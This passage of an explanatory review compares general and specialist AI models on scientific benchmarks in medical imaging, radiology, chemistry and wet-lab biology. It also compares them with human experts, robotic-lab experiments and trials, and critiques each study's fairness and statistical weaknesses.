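| OctoMed-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 15.5 | 9.9 | +5.6 |
| MedGemma-4B | Gemma 3 4B | 18.7 | 13.4 | +5.3 |
| Lingshu-32B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 13.8 | 12.4 | +1.4 |

These are the three best results, and only about half of the medical models beat their base models. LLaVA-Med-7B did worse than its base model on all three kinds of multiple-choice naming task. Models trained on more medical data tended to gain more, but the models also differed in size and training method.

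Medical training also changed which questions the model got wrong much more than it changed the total score. MedGemma-4B scored five points higher than its base model, but on about 32% of the questions one model was right and the other wrong. A hospital that switched to the medical model would introduce nearly three new errors for every four it fixed.

The advantage of specialist models depends on the type of image. Medical models beat non-medical ones in 62% of the comparisons by image type, and did best on near-infrared images, phase-contrast microscopy (a way of viewing transparent living cells) and specular microscopy, which photographs the cells at the back of the cornea. Picking the best three of 35 types after seeing the results exaggerates the lead on those three. Still, a model trained on many images of some types and few of others is likely to have an uneven advantage. BioCLIP 2's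 results against SigLIP 2 in ecology are also uneven, strong on fungi and weak on animal behavior.

The choice of test changes the result even more. D'Cunha and colleagues ran the same pairs on three older medical tests, PathVQA, VQA-RAD and SLAKE, and every medical model beat its base. On the corresponding parts of MMBU, OctoMed still beat its base, MedGemma matched its base, and the Lingshu models scored below theirs. Developers of medical models often train on public questions from the older tests, and this is a likely reason for the difference. D'Cunha and colleagues point out that the tests differ in other ways too.

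General models from the leading companies again scored highest. On multiple-choice questions about what a whole image shows, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.478 and MedGemma-4B scored 0.317, compared with about 0.2 for guessing. The scores are F1 values pooled over all the questions, which for this kind of question is close to accuracy. Opus 5 also had the highest score on every other task in the main comparison. All the models did poorly at finding objects, and only Opus 5 beat guessing when choosing between boxes, with 0.203 against 0.172.

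### GPT-Rosalind on LifeSciBench

OpenAI, by contrast, reports that its specialist model GPT-Rosalind passed 36.1% of the LifeSciBench tasks, compared with 25.7% for GPT-5.5 and 23.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to OpenAI's system card, the June version of GPT-Rosalind is GPT-5.5 with further training, and it performs about as well as GPT-5.5 outside biology. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is therefore also between a specialist and its own base model, which was among the strongest models of the time.

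The size of the gain depends on the measure. GPT-Rosalind's pass rate was 10.4 percentage points higher, but its share of the available marks was only 5.7 points higher, because a small improvement can lift many answers above the 70% pass mark. The gain was smaller on MedChemBench, another OpenAI test, which covers the chemistry of drugs. GPT-Rosalind scored 27.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 25.1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI全新生命科学模型曝光，或瞄准AI制药* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site.

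The gain on LifeSciBench was also uneven. Liu and colleagues compared the two models by type of criterion. GPT-Rosalind scored 8.6 points higher for explaining mechanisms, 7.9 higher for designing experiments and 7.8 higher for criticism and validation, but only 0.1 higher for producing an exact object such as a DNA construct. The biology training therefore improved written scientific judgment but barely changed performance on exact outputs. OpenAI both made the test and developed the models, as the paper discloses, and this could matter most for the judgment criteria. Joy Jiao, who leads life-sciences research at OpenAI, told R&D World that GPT-Rosalind has deeper knowledge of biochemistry but that the company's research workflows also run well with GPT-5.5.

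GPT-Rosalind had the highest average score on 386 of the 750 tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro alone had the highest on 214. Gemini's 214 leads do not necessarily make it a specialist in those tasks. Three of the five models were OpenAI's, and GPT-Rosalind and GPT-5.5 are close relatives, so they tend to do well on the same tasks and split the leads. Gemini had no relative in the comparison. If two unrelated models were equally good and the others never won, each would lead on about half of the tasks, so 214 is not surprising for a model that scored six points lower than GPT-Rosalind. Some of these leads are probably also tiny or due to chance.

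Gemini's wins came more often on difficult tasks that require exact outputs, DNA or protein sequences, or constructs, and GPT-Rosalind gained almost nothing over its base model on those tasks. A laboratory that designs constructs therefore has reason to try Gemini first, whatever the overall ranking.

### The gain and the head start

Most of these results are consistent once the effect of the specialist training is separated from the strength of the base model. A specialist model outscores a general model when its training adds more points than the general model's lead over the specialist's base model. The table shows this comparison for the two studies that report all the necessary scores. The GPT-Rosalind rows use the average share of marks.

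| Specialist and its general counterpart | Points gained over the counterpart | General rival | Rival's lead over the counterpart | Specialist minus rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AstroSage 70B, Llama 3.1 70B | 7.4 | GPT-OSS 20B | 6.9 | +0.5 |
| AstroSage 70B, Llama 3.1 70B | 7.4 | GPT-OSS 120B | 39.5 | −32.1 |
| GPT-Rosalind, GPT-5.5 | 5.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.4 | +6.1 |
| GPT-Rosalind, GPT-5.5 | 5.7 | GPT-6 Astra | 8.4 | −2.7 |

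AstroSage and GPT-Rosalind gained similar amounts from specialist training, and the difference in how they compare with general models comes almost entirely from their base models. AstroSage started from a model that stronger general models had far surpassed, while GPT-Rosalind started from one of the best available. The last row is less certain, because GPT-6 Astra's September score may come from a changed version of LifeSciBench. If the versions are comparable, one generation of general progress raised scores more than GPT-Rosalind's biology training did. Specialists would then have to be rebuilt regularly to stay ahead, and OpenAI seems to be doing so. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), dated October 30, covers a newer version with its own tests in medicinal chemistry, genomics and applied research.

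General training can also produce narrow skills. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, reports that general GPT-6 models design proteins and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. Such test results are a better sign of skill than a written answer, but they do not show how the general models compare with programs built only for protein design.

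The kind of training matters as well as the amount. LLaVA-Med was trained mostly on figures and captions from biomedical papers and did worse than its base model on several tasks. AstroLLaMA, trained on astronomy papers, scored below its general counterpart, though by less than the margin of error. OctoMed and the newer AstroSage, whose developers also trained them to reason, gained 5.6 and 7.4 points. Training on more of a field's literature may therefore help less than training to solve its problems. This is a guess, because there are so few models and they differ in many other ways.

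### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

The science model and the general model should start from the same base and get the same amount of extra training, differing only in the material they are trained on. Otherwise a gain could come from extra training of any kind. Both should have the same tools, time and grader. The questions should be new to both models and written by people with no stake in either.

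| Study | Same base model | Questions new to the models | Independent test makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEE | No | Partly, 67 use unpublished data | No, Alibaba makes three of the general models |
| Astronomy | Probably, for the 70B pair | Unknown, the exams are public | The exams yes, the researchers no |
| MMBU | Yes | More likely than on older tests | Yes, a university-led group |
| LifeSciBench | Yes | Outsiders can't check | No, OpenAI makes both models |

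None of the studies gives the base model an equal amount of extra general training, so the gains they attribute to specialist training may come from training longer. MMBU is the fairest of the four, but its medical models have only 4 to 32 billion parameters. The only comparison with a leading base model is OpenAI's own.

Han and colleagues have already scored GPT-5.5 on SEE (41.3%). Running GPT-Rosalind on the same questions would take little extra work and would show whether its biology training helps on a test that OpenAI did not write. OpenAI would have to agree, because only organizations it approves can use GPT-Rosalind.

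## Comparisons with human experts and with real research work

A score of 45% on a specialist test could be poor, or it could be better than most people in the field would manage. Test makers can find out by giving people the same questions, but the comparison depends on who those people were and what help they had.

### Radiologists and trainees

Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, compared five models with eight doctors on 50 difficult scans. Two board-certified radiologists picked the cases from submissions by colleagues at several institutions, keeping only those with one clear diagnosis that the image alone could establish. Four board-certified radiologists and four trainees each gave one diagnosis per case, earning a point for an exact match and half a point for a partly correct answer. The methods section doesn't mention a time limit for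 the doctors or whether they could look anything up.

The radiologists averaged 83% and the trainees 45%. GPT-5 was the best model at 30%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro (29%), o3 (23%), Grok 4 (12%) and Claude Opus 4.1 (1%). With only 50 cases, the order of the top three models is uncertain, but the gap between any of them and the radiologists is far larger than the margin of error.

The trainees' overall average of 45% is doubtful, because Datta and colleagues also report that the trainees scored above 50% on all three types of scan. Each group's average in the table is weighted by the number of scans of each type.

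| Group | CT, 24 scans (%) | MRI, 13 scans (%) | X-ray, 13 scans (%) | Weighted average (%) | Published average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 79 | 98 | 89 | 87 | 83 |
| Trainees | 57 | 58 | 53 | 56 | 45 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 45 | 31 | 30 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 35 | 22 | 29 | 29 |
| o3 | 19 | 33 | 22 | 23 | 23 |

The doctors' figures do not add up, though the models' do. The error could be in either set of human results, and it affects a later claim. Two months after the first results, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, reported that the new model scored 51% in the web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through Google's programming interface. Both figures beat the trainees' reported 45%, but if the trainees really averaged 56%, the web result was below theirs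 and the other was level with it. With only 50 cases, the margin of error on 51% is up to 14 points either way, so the claim that the model surpassed trainees was weak even without the arithmetic problem.

The improvement over GPT-5's 30% is more convincing, since the team kept the cases private and changed nothing else in the set-up. In one case that earlier models had missed, GPT-5 had mistaken appendicitis for a small-bowel intussusception, in which one section of intestine slides into the next. Gemini 3.0 Pro located the swollen appendix and diagnosed appendicitis.

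General scores were a poor guide to how Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 compare with radiologists. Their MMMU-Pro scores were within nine points of the best human experts' score on the original MMMU, but they were more than 50 points behind the radiologists on the radiology cases. MMMU-Pro ranked the two models in the same order as the radiology cases did, but one pair is almost no evidence that general scores predict specialist rankings.

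Other radiology exams give different impressions of the same generation of models. Yuichiro Hirano of the University of Tokyo and colleagues tested eight models on questions from Japan's radiology board exam. Morton reports in *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam* that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, and Hirano's team called the two models' gains substantial. A model can evidently do best on a board exam and still get most of the hard scans wrong.

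Results have been worse on the British exam for the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the maker of a radiology model, uses two parts of the exam. The first has sheets of X-rays to be read quickly, about half of them normal, and the second has sheets of 25 abnormal X-rays. No general model passed any of the 70 sheets in the first format or the 16 in the second, and neither did the medical model MedGemma.

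The number of passes doesn't show how close a model came to passing, because a model that narrowly misses the pass mark on every sheet gets the same zero as one that knows nothing. The company says all outside models scored well below the mark on the 25-case sheets. It estimated those marks itself by the Angoff method, in which experts judge how likely a barely competent candidate is to get each question right, and its own radiologists checked a sample. A company that sells a radiology model benefits from strict marks, so the result needs outside replication.

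### Knowing when not to answer

The second version of Radiology's Last Exam has 200 cases. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the benchmark's team ran 16 models on them in 2026 and compared the results with those of a panel of radiologists. Each answer came with a confidence rating from 0 to 4. At full confidence, a correct answer earns full points and a wrong one loses the same number. Answering "I don't know" is allowed and scores zero.

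Let *m* be the points for a case and *p* the chance that a fully confident answer is right. The expected score is

*pm* − (1 − *p*)*m* = (2*p* − 1)*m*

which is positive only if *p* is above one half. A model that gets half of the 200 cases right and is fully confident about all of them therefore scores 0 out of 2,000. If it got the same 100 cases right and answered "I don't know" to the rest, it would score 1,000.

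The radiologists scored 988.7 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest plain accuracy of the models, close to that of the radiologists. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led on a third measure, which rewards models for passing the right cases to a human. As in the tests of biotechnology images, the best model depends on what the user needs. A clinic that sends every scan to a radiologist anyway might choose Gemini, while one that wants some answers without review would do better with a model that passes the right cases to a human.

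Open-weight models and models trained for medicine did badly on the main measure because they tried nearly every case and were often wrong, with medium to high confidence. Medical training had not taught models to abstain. Neither a general accuracy score nor the first version of the radiology test could have revealed this. The results predate GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, and the team plans to add newer models.

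### Chemists, students and the general public

The human comparison in LabOPBench covers organic chemistry. Li and colleagues built the 756 questions from real laboratory material such as photographs of flasks, instrument screens and spectra. Each question describes the state of an experiment and asks, for example, what went wrong and what to do next. Markers give each answer 0 to 3 points.

Five undergraduates and five PhD participants, all with hands-on laboratory experience, each answered the same 100 questions without reference works, AI tools or other outside help. The models had no tools either. Li and colleagues then retested the models after replacing each image with one from another question in the same narrow category, so a question about a chromatography plate still came with a picture of a chromatography plate.

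| | Correct images (%) | Wrong images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PhD participants, average | 45.9 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.5 | 19.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.0 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 39.0 | 19.4 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 37.8 | 19.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 35.4 | 20.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 34.5 | 21.6 |
| Undergraduates, average | 31.0 | – |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 26.9 | 13.9 |

Seven of the eight models outscored the best undergraduate, who got 34.4%, though Grok did so by only 0.1 points. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also beat one of the five PhD participants, who got 40.8%. The other four participants with PhDs scored between 46.5% and 48.4%. Because the PhD group was so small, the 95% interval for its average runs from about 42% to 50%, so the test cannot show that chemists at this level are better than the two leading models.

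The PhD average of 46% is low partly because the marking is strict. An answer with the right core judgment that leaves out a cause or a check gets 2 of the 3 points. The models rarely got full marks either. Claude Opus 4.7 got them on 17 of 100 answers, GPT-5.5 on 11 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 6. The ban on references also makes the setting artificial, because a chemist with a puzzling result would normally look it up, ask a colleague or run a quick check. The 46% therefore measures what chemists can judge from a picture and a few lines of text, which is less than they achieve at the bench.

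Two language models marked everyone's answers. Li and colleagues compared these marks with those of two experts on a sample of Claude Opus 4.7's answers, and 98% were within half a point of the experts' average. They did not check the marks on the students' answers this way. If the students wrote more tersely than the models, the automated graders may have marked them differently.

With the wrong images, the models' average score fell from 37.5% to 19.3%. They kept about half their marks, which puts an upper limit on how much the pictures contributed. The drop reflects both the loss of useful evidence and the misleading evidence in the wrong pictures. A model that noticed the mismatch and said so would probably have lost marks too. The rank correlation between scores with the right and wrong images is only 0.24, so how well the models could do from the text alone had little to do with their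 order on the real test.

Experts reviewed incomplete answers from the three best models and attributed 40% of the errors they labeled to misread evidence. In another 36%, the model's diagnosis or advice conflicted with the evidence. One case involved thin-layer chromatography, in which a solvent carries a sample up a coated plate and separates it into spots. The spots showed that the solvent was unsuitable, but the model's diagnosis was that the chemist had applied too much sample, so a chemist following its advice would have run the next plate with the same solvent.

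Models look much better when compared with people who are not specialists. In the clearest recent case, *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (2026) gave three models a standard 53-question test of chart reading, 120 times per question, and compared them with the general public. Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 each did better than people on 47 questions, and Claude 4.5 did better on 40. A model counted as better if it led by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 or if it scored perfectly, so it could count as better on a question that nearly everyone gets right. The human scores came from the test's original paper, not from people tested alongside the models. A result like this could lead to a headline that a model beats humans at reading visualizations, but it doesn't show how the model compares with a scientist reading a gel.

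### Tests built from laboratory records

Images in published papers are usually the best ones a team produced. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* argues that benchmarks built on these images miss the failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations of ordinary laboratory work. OpenAI released BioBasicsBench on November 6, 2026, to cover these. It worked with Ligo, an enzyme design company, to turn real experiments into 100 tasks with gels, plates of bacterial colonies, microscope images and instrument readings.

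According to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese article on the test, GPT-6 Astra averaged 66.7% of the available marks and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 43.8%, both at a high reasoning setting. Both models also have scores on OpenAI's other biology tests.

| Test by OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LifeSciBench, share of marks | 60.3 | 59.9 | 0.4 |
| GeneBench-Pro, share of problems solved | 37.1 | 32.3 | 4.8 |
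| BioBasicsBench, share of marks | 66.7 | 43.8 | 22.9 |

A laboratory would have a strong reason to switch to the newer model based on BioBasicsBench, but no reason based on LifeSciBench. The tests' settings may differ, but that probably does not explain the whole gap. One plausible reason is that many LifeSciBench tasks reward written judgment, while BioBasicsBench depends on extracting information from raw data, where the newer model seems to have improved most. Although all three are specialist biology tests from one company, a score on one does not reliably predict scores on the others.

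OpenAI warned that the higher score doesn't make the model reliable in the laboratory, and named image reading, the use of experimental controls and attention to context as weak points. One task was a colony PCR, in which biologists copy a stretch of DNA from several bacterial colonies and use the lengths of the copies to find the colony they want. GPT-6 Astra correctly distinguished the two patterns of bands on the gel but misidentified them, so it picked the wrong colony. A rubric might give it some marks for seeing the bands, even though a laboratory that followed its answer would have grown the wrong bacteria.

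In a counting task, the same model missed some colonies and counted some that weren't there, and its total was about 12% too high. That figure understates the mistakes because the missed colonies partly cancel out the extra ones. On a plate with 100 colonies, a model that missed 10 and counted 22 that weren't there would report 112.

The questions in BioBasicsBench are mostly about existing evidence. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) test AI agents on deciding what to do next. Their company, Gamow Labs, drew 20 past decisions from its records of drug discovery and genomics work. For each one, an agent gets the records that existed at the time and must commit to a next step. The company then grades the answer on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory concluded and did.

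GPT-6 Astra passed 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 40.5%, but Astra took a median of 5 minutes per task and Opus took 35. Grok 4.7 (29.6%), Muse Spark 1.3 (28.2%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (18.4%) came next. Astra and Opus are also within a point of each other on Artificial Analysis's general index, so for these two, similar general scores went with similar pass rates. Each agent ran each task only once, and the 95% intervals for the top two are about 7 or 8 points either way.

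The agents passed 47% of the criteria for saying what a measurement is, but only 21% of those for choosing, committing or ranking. None passed any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. All five agents failed the same 182 of the 406 criteria, so even picking the best of their answers for every criterion would give a score of only 55%.

Shared failures could mean the models have the same blind spot, or that the criteria record one laboratory's habits. Reilly and colleagues tested this on five decisions that every agent got wrong. When they added one sentence to the task pointing to evidence the agent already had, GPT-6 Astra made the laboratory's choice in all five.

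One of the five was about preparing DNA for sequencing with Tn5, an enzyme that cuts DNA into pieces. All the agents preferred a setting that gave a most common fragment length of 238 base pairs but left many fragments longer than 1,000. The laboratory had chosen one with a most common length of 210 and few long fragments. When told to judge the whole size distribution, GPT-6 Astra agreed with the laboratory. Its score on the task rose only from 35% to 40%, so few of the marks depended on the choice of setting, even though it was the important decision.

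The hints show that the laboratory's choices follow from the evidence once someone points to the right part of it. The hint writers knew the answers, so the hints don't show that most biologists would have found that part unaided. A score for human biologists would settle this, but the company's announcement doesn't give one. Gamow Labs also reworked any task that a model solved easily, which keeps the test hard but, as with Humanity's Last Exam, makes tasks with questionable answers more likely to remain in it. Gamow Labs offers to produce such tasks for other companies, so it has an interest in showing that models need them.

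### Analyses that look right

BIABench tests AI agents on microscopy analysis from published research. A team from the University of Notre Dame, the German institute ISAS and the University of Tartu took the raw images from 16 papers and asked agents to reproduce a main result of each. The agents had to choose a method, write the code and deliver files that the researchers could compare with the published result. 科技行者's *AI能自己做显微镜图像分析了吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports the main findings.

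The best agents scored between 0.85 and 0.96 out of 1 on three simple tasks, including counting cells in a flat image. On harder data, no agent scored above 0.19 at measuring how pores assemble in a cell nucleus, or above 0.05 at counting spots in three dimensions.

Agents made for biology had no advantage over general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which had the best or joint-best result on 14 of the 16 tasks. Replacing DeepSeek's cheap V4-Flash with the stronger Claude Opus 5 raised the average score from 0.52 to 0.65 in DeepSeek's agent program, but barely changed it in Claude Code. A model's general score would therefore predict little unless the buyer also knew which program would run it.

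The team ran each agent three times on each task, and in 40% of the agent-task pairs the scores differed by more than 0.2. Random variation between runs accounted for 21% of the variance in scores, and the choice of agent accounted for 3%. Five of the agents would be almost level if each were judged by its best run.

The team also had a language model judge whether each analysis followed good practice, for example by measuring on the original data and putting scale bars on the figures. These marks correlated at 0.29 with the accuracy of the results, and at 0.09 without the runs that failed almost completely. A cell biologist who reviewed 20 runs did no better, with a correlation of −0.03, and gave five failed runs 0.74 to 0.82 for their process. In one run, Codex used a standard method and ranked the experimental conditions correctly, but it underestimated the number of spots about thirtyfold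 because it never checked its detection threshold against the images. A scientist can't judge such an analysis by how professional it looks, and would have to count some spots by hand to check it.

### Questions and whole projects

The steps of a research project depend on one another. In December 2025, Song and colleagues from Cornell, MIT and other institutions published a benchmark that includes both questions and whole projects from the same research areas. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research*, it has eight projects and 1,125 questions, which cover 43 research scenarios in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. In each project, a model proposes a hypothesis, tests it by computer and uses the result to revise it.

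GPT-5 scored 0.86 on the general science test GPQA Diamond, but between 0.60 and 0.75 on the new questions, depending on the field. Its scores on individual scenarios varied much more, from 0.85 for planning how to make a molecule (retrosynthesis) to 0.23 for working out a molecule's structure from a spectrum.

Scores on questions did not predict success in the corresponding projects. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4 averaged 25% on questions that asked them to predict the properties of transition metal complexes, which are compounds built around a metal atom. Yet in the corresponding project, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 found the best complexes among millions of candidates. In retrosynthesis, the models scored well on the questions but proposed routes that did not work.

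The search needs one good result from many tries, while the synthesis needs every step to work. If each proposal in a search has a one-in-ten chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. A model that gets each step of a six-step synthesis right 85% of the time completes the route only 0.85⁶, or 38%, of the time. These chances are invented and real steps aren't independent, but they show how a model that answers questions poorly can do well on a search and one that answers them well can do badly on a synthesis. Anyone using question scores to choose a model for a project should first ask whether one mistake would make the project fail.

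The questions and the projects run on a computer, but AISLE (AI Scientists' Last Exam), which 13 research groups released on November 8, 2026, also uses laboratory equipment. Seven models planned experiments for automated laboratories in Sydney and Singapore, which carried them out and returned the measurements to the models for the next round. DeepTech reports that the laboratories ran 4,079 experiments this way.

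The chemistry was deliberately cheap and quick. In one task, the model mixes four or eight ingredients to match a target color, usually within 12 rounds. With four ingredients, 3 of 54 runs in Sydney and 15 runs in Singapore met the strict standard. With eight ingredients, none of 54 runs did. GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 for optimization in a simulated laboratory and 16.46 in the real one, and the other models generally did worse on real equipment too. A simulated score of 90 is therefore a poor guide to performance in a real laboratory.

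The team also introduced a hidden fault in the machines' liquid handling partway through some runs. Of the 20 runs that the fault affected, 12 got back to the target. Gemini, which had the best score for optimizing real experiments, did not recover in any of its three runs. Claude retested an old recipe, got a different result and inferred that something had changed, but it kept combining the old data with the new and recovered only in the last round. Kimi also detected the change but attributed it to noise.

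GPT-5.5 had the highest combined score (41.19) of the models that completed all the real-laboratory tests, but no model led on every dimension. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.53 on optimization and 24.98 on a safety test in which models had to reach a target without entering a forbidden range. No model fully passed the safety test.

### Trials with people and robots

Some results come from real research rather than benchmarks. The largest is reported in OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), which describes work with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Cell-free synthesis makes proteins from the contents of cells without keeping the cells alive. GPT-5 designed mixtures, Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested them, and the model revised its designs. Over six rounds they tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of production by 40% compared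 with the best earlier recipe. OpenAI's earlier *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reported that GPT-5's changes made a DNA cloning procedure 79 times more efficient.

Both are measured gains in the laboratory, which is better evidence of usefulness than any written answer. Neither figure shows how much of the gain depended on this particular model. A simple search program with the same robots and 36,000 tries might also have found cheaper mixtures. The task was also favorable. OpenAI's Joy Jiao told Scientific American, in *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, that the team chose a protein that glows green because success is quick and easy to see. Most biology gives no such signal, and she said that designing experiments is generally hard to do and hard to check.

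*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Novices who had help from mid-2025 models were not significantly more likely to complete a core set of tasks than those without it. Random assignment should have made the groups alike in other respects, so the trial is stronger evidence about the models' usefulness than any comparison of test scores.

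The trial's result is still weak evidence that the help was worthless. If the trial split the volunteers evenly, the margin of error on the difference between the two completion rates could be as wide as 16 points, enough to hide a useful gain. The result also doesn't apply to today's models or to experienced scientists. A novice may fail because of poor pipetting, which written advice can't fix, whereas robots did the handling in the protein work. The two findings are therefore compatible, but the studies differ so much that this explanation is a guess.

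The Decoder cites a 2025 Polish study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies, in which a camera examines the bowel. Their detection rate for precancerous growths in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics could have contributed, and software that detects growths is a much narrower tool than a multimodal model. A benchmark of the software alone could not have revealed such an effect on doctors.

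None of these studies compares general and specialist scores as forecasts of what people achieve with a model. A trial that compares people with and without a model's help produces one result, and testing a forecast requires results for several models. Extending Hong's design to several models would take many more participants. Splitting 153 volunteers among six models would give each model about 25 users, and the margin of error on the difference between two models could reach 28 points. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 190 people per model, or more than 1,100 in total. Even then, a rank correlation across six models would have to reach 0.89 to be distinguishable from chance.

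Robotic laboratories make this cheaper because they need no volunteers. AISLE already reports real-experiment results for seven models on the same equipment, and a researcher could compare these results with the models' scores on a general index and on a specialist test. With seven models, the comparison would reveal only a large difference in how well the two scores predict the results, but it would need no new experiments.
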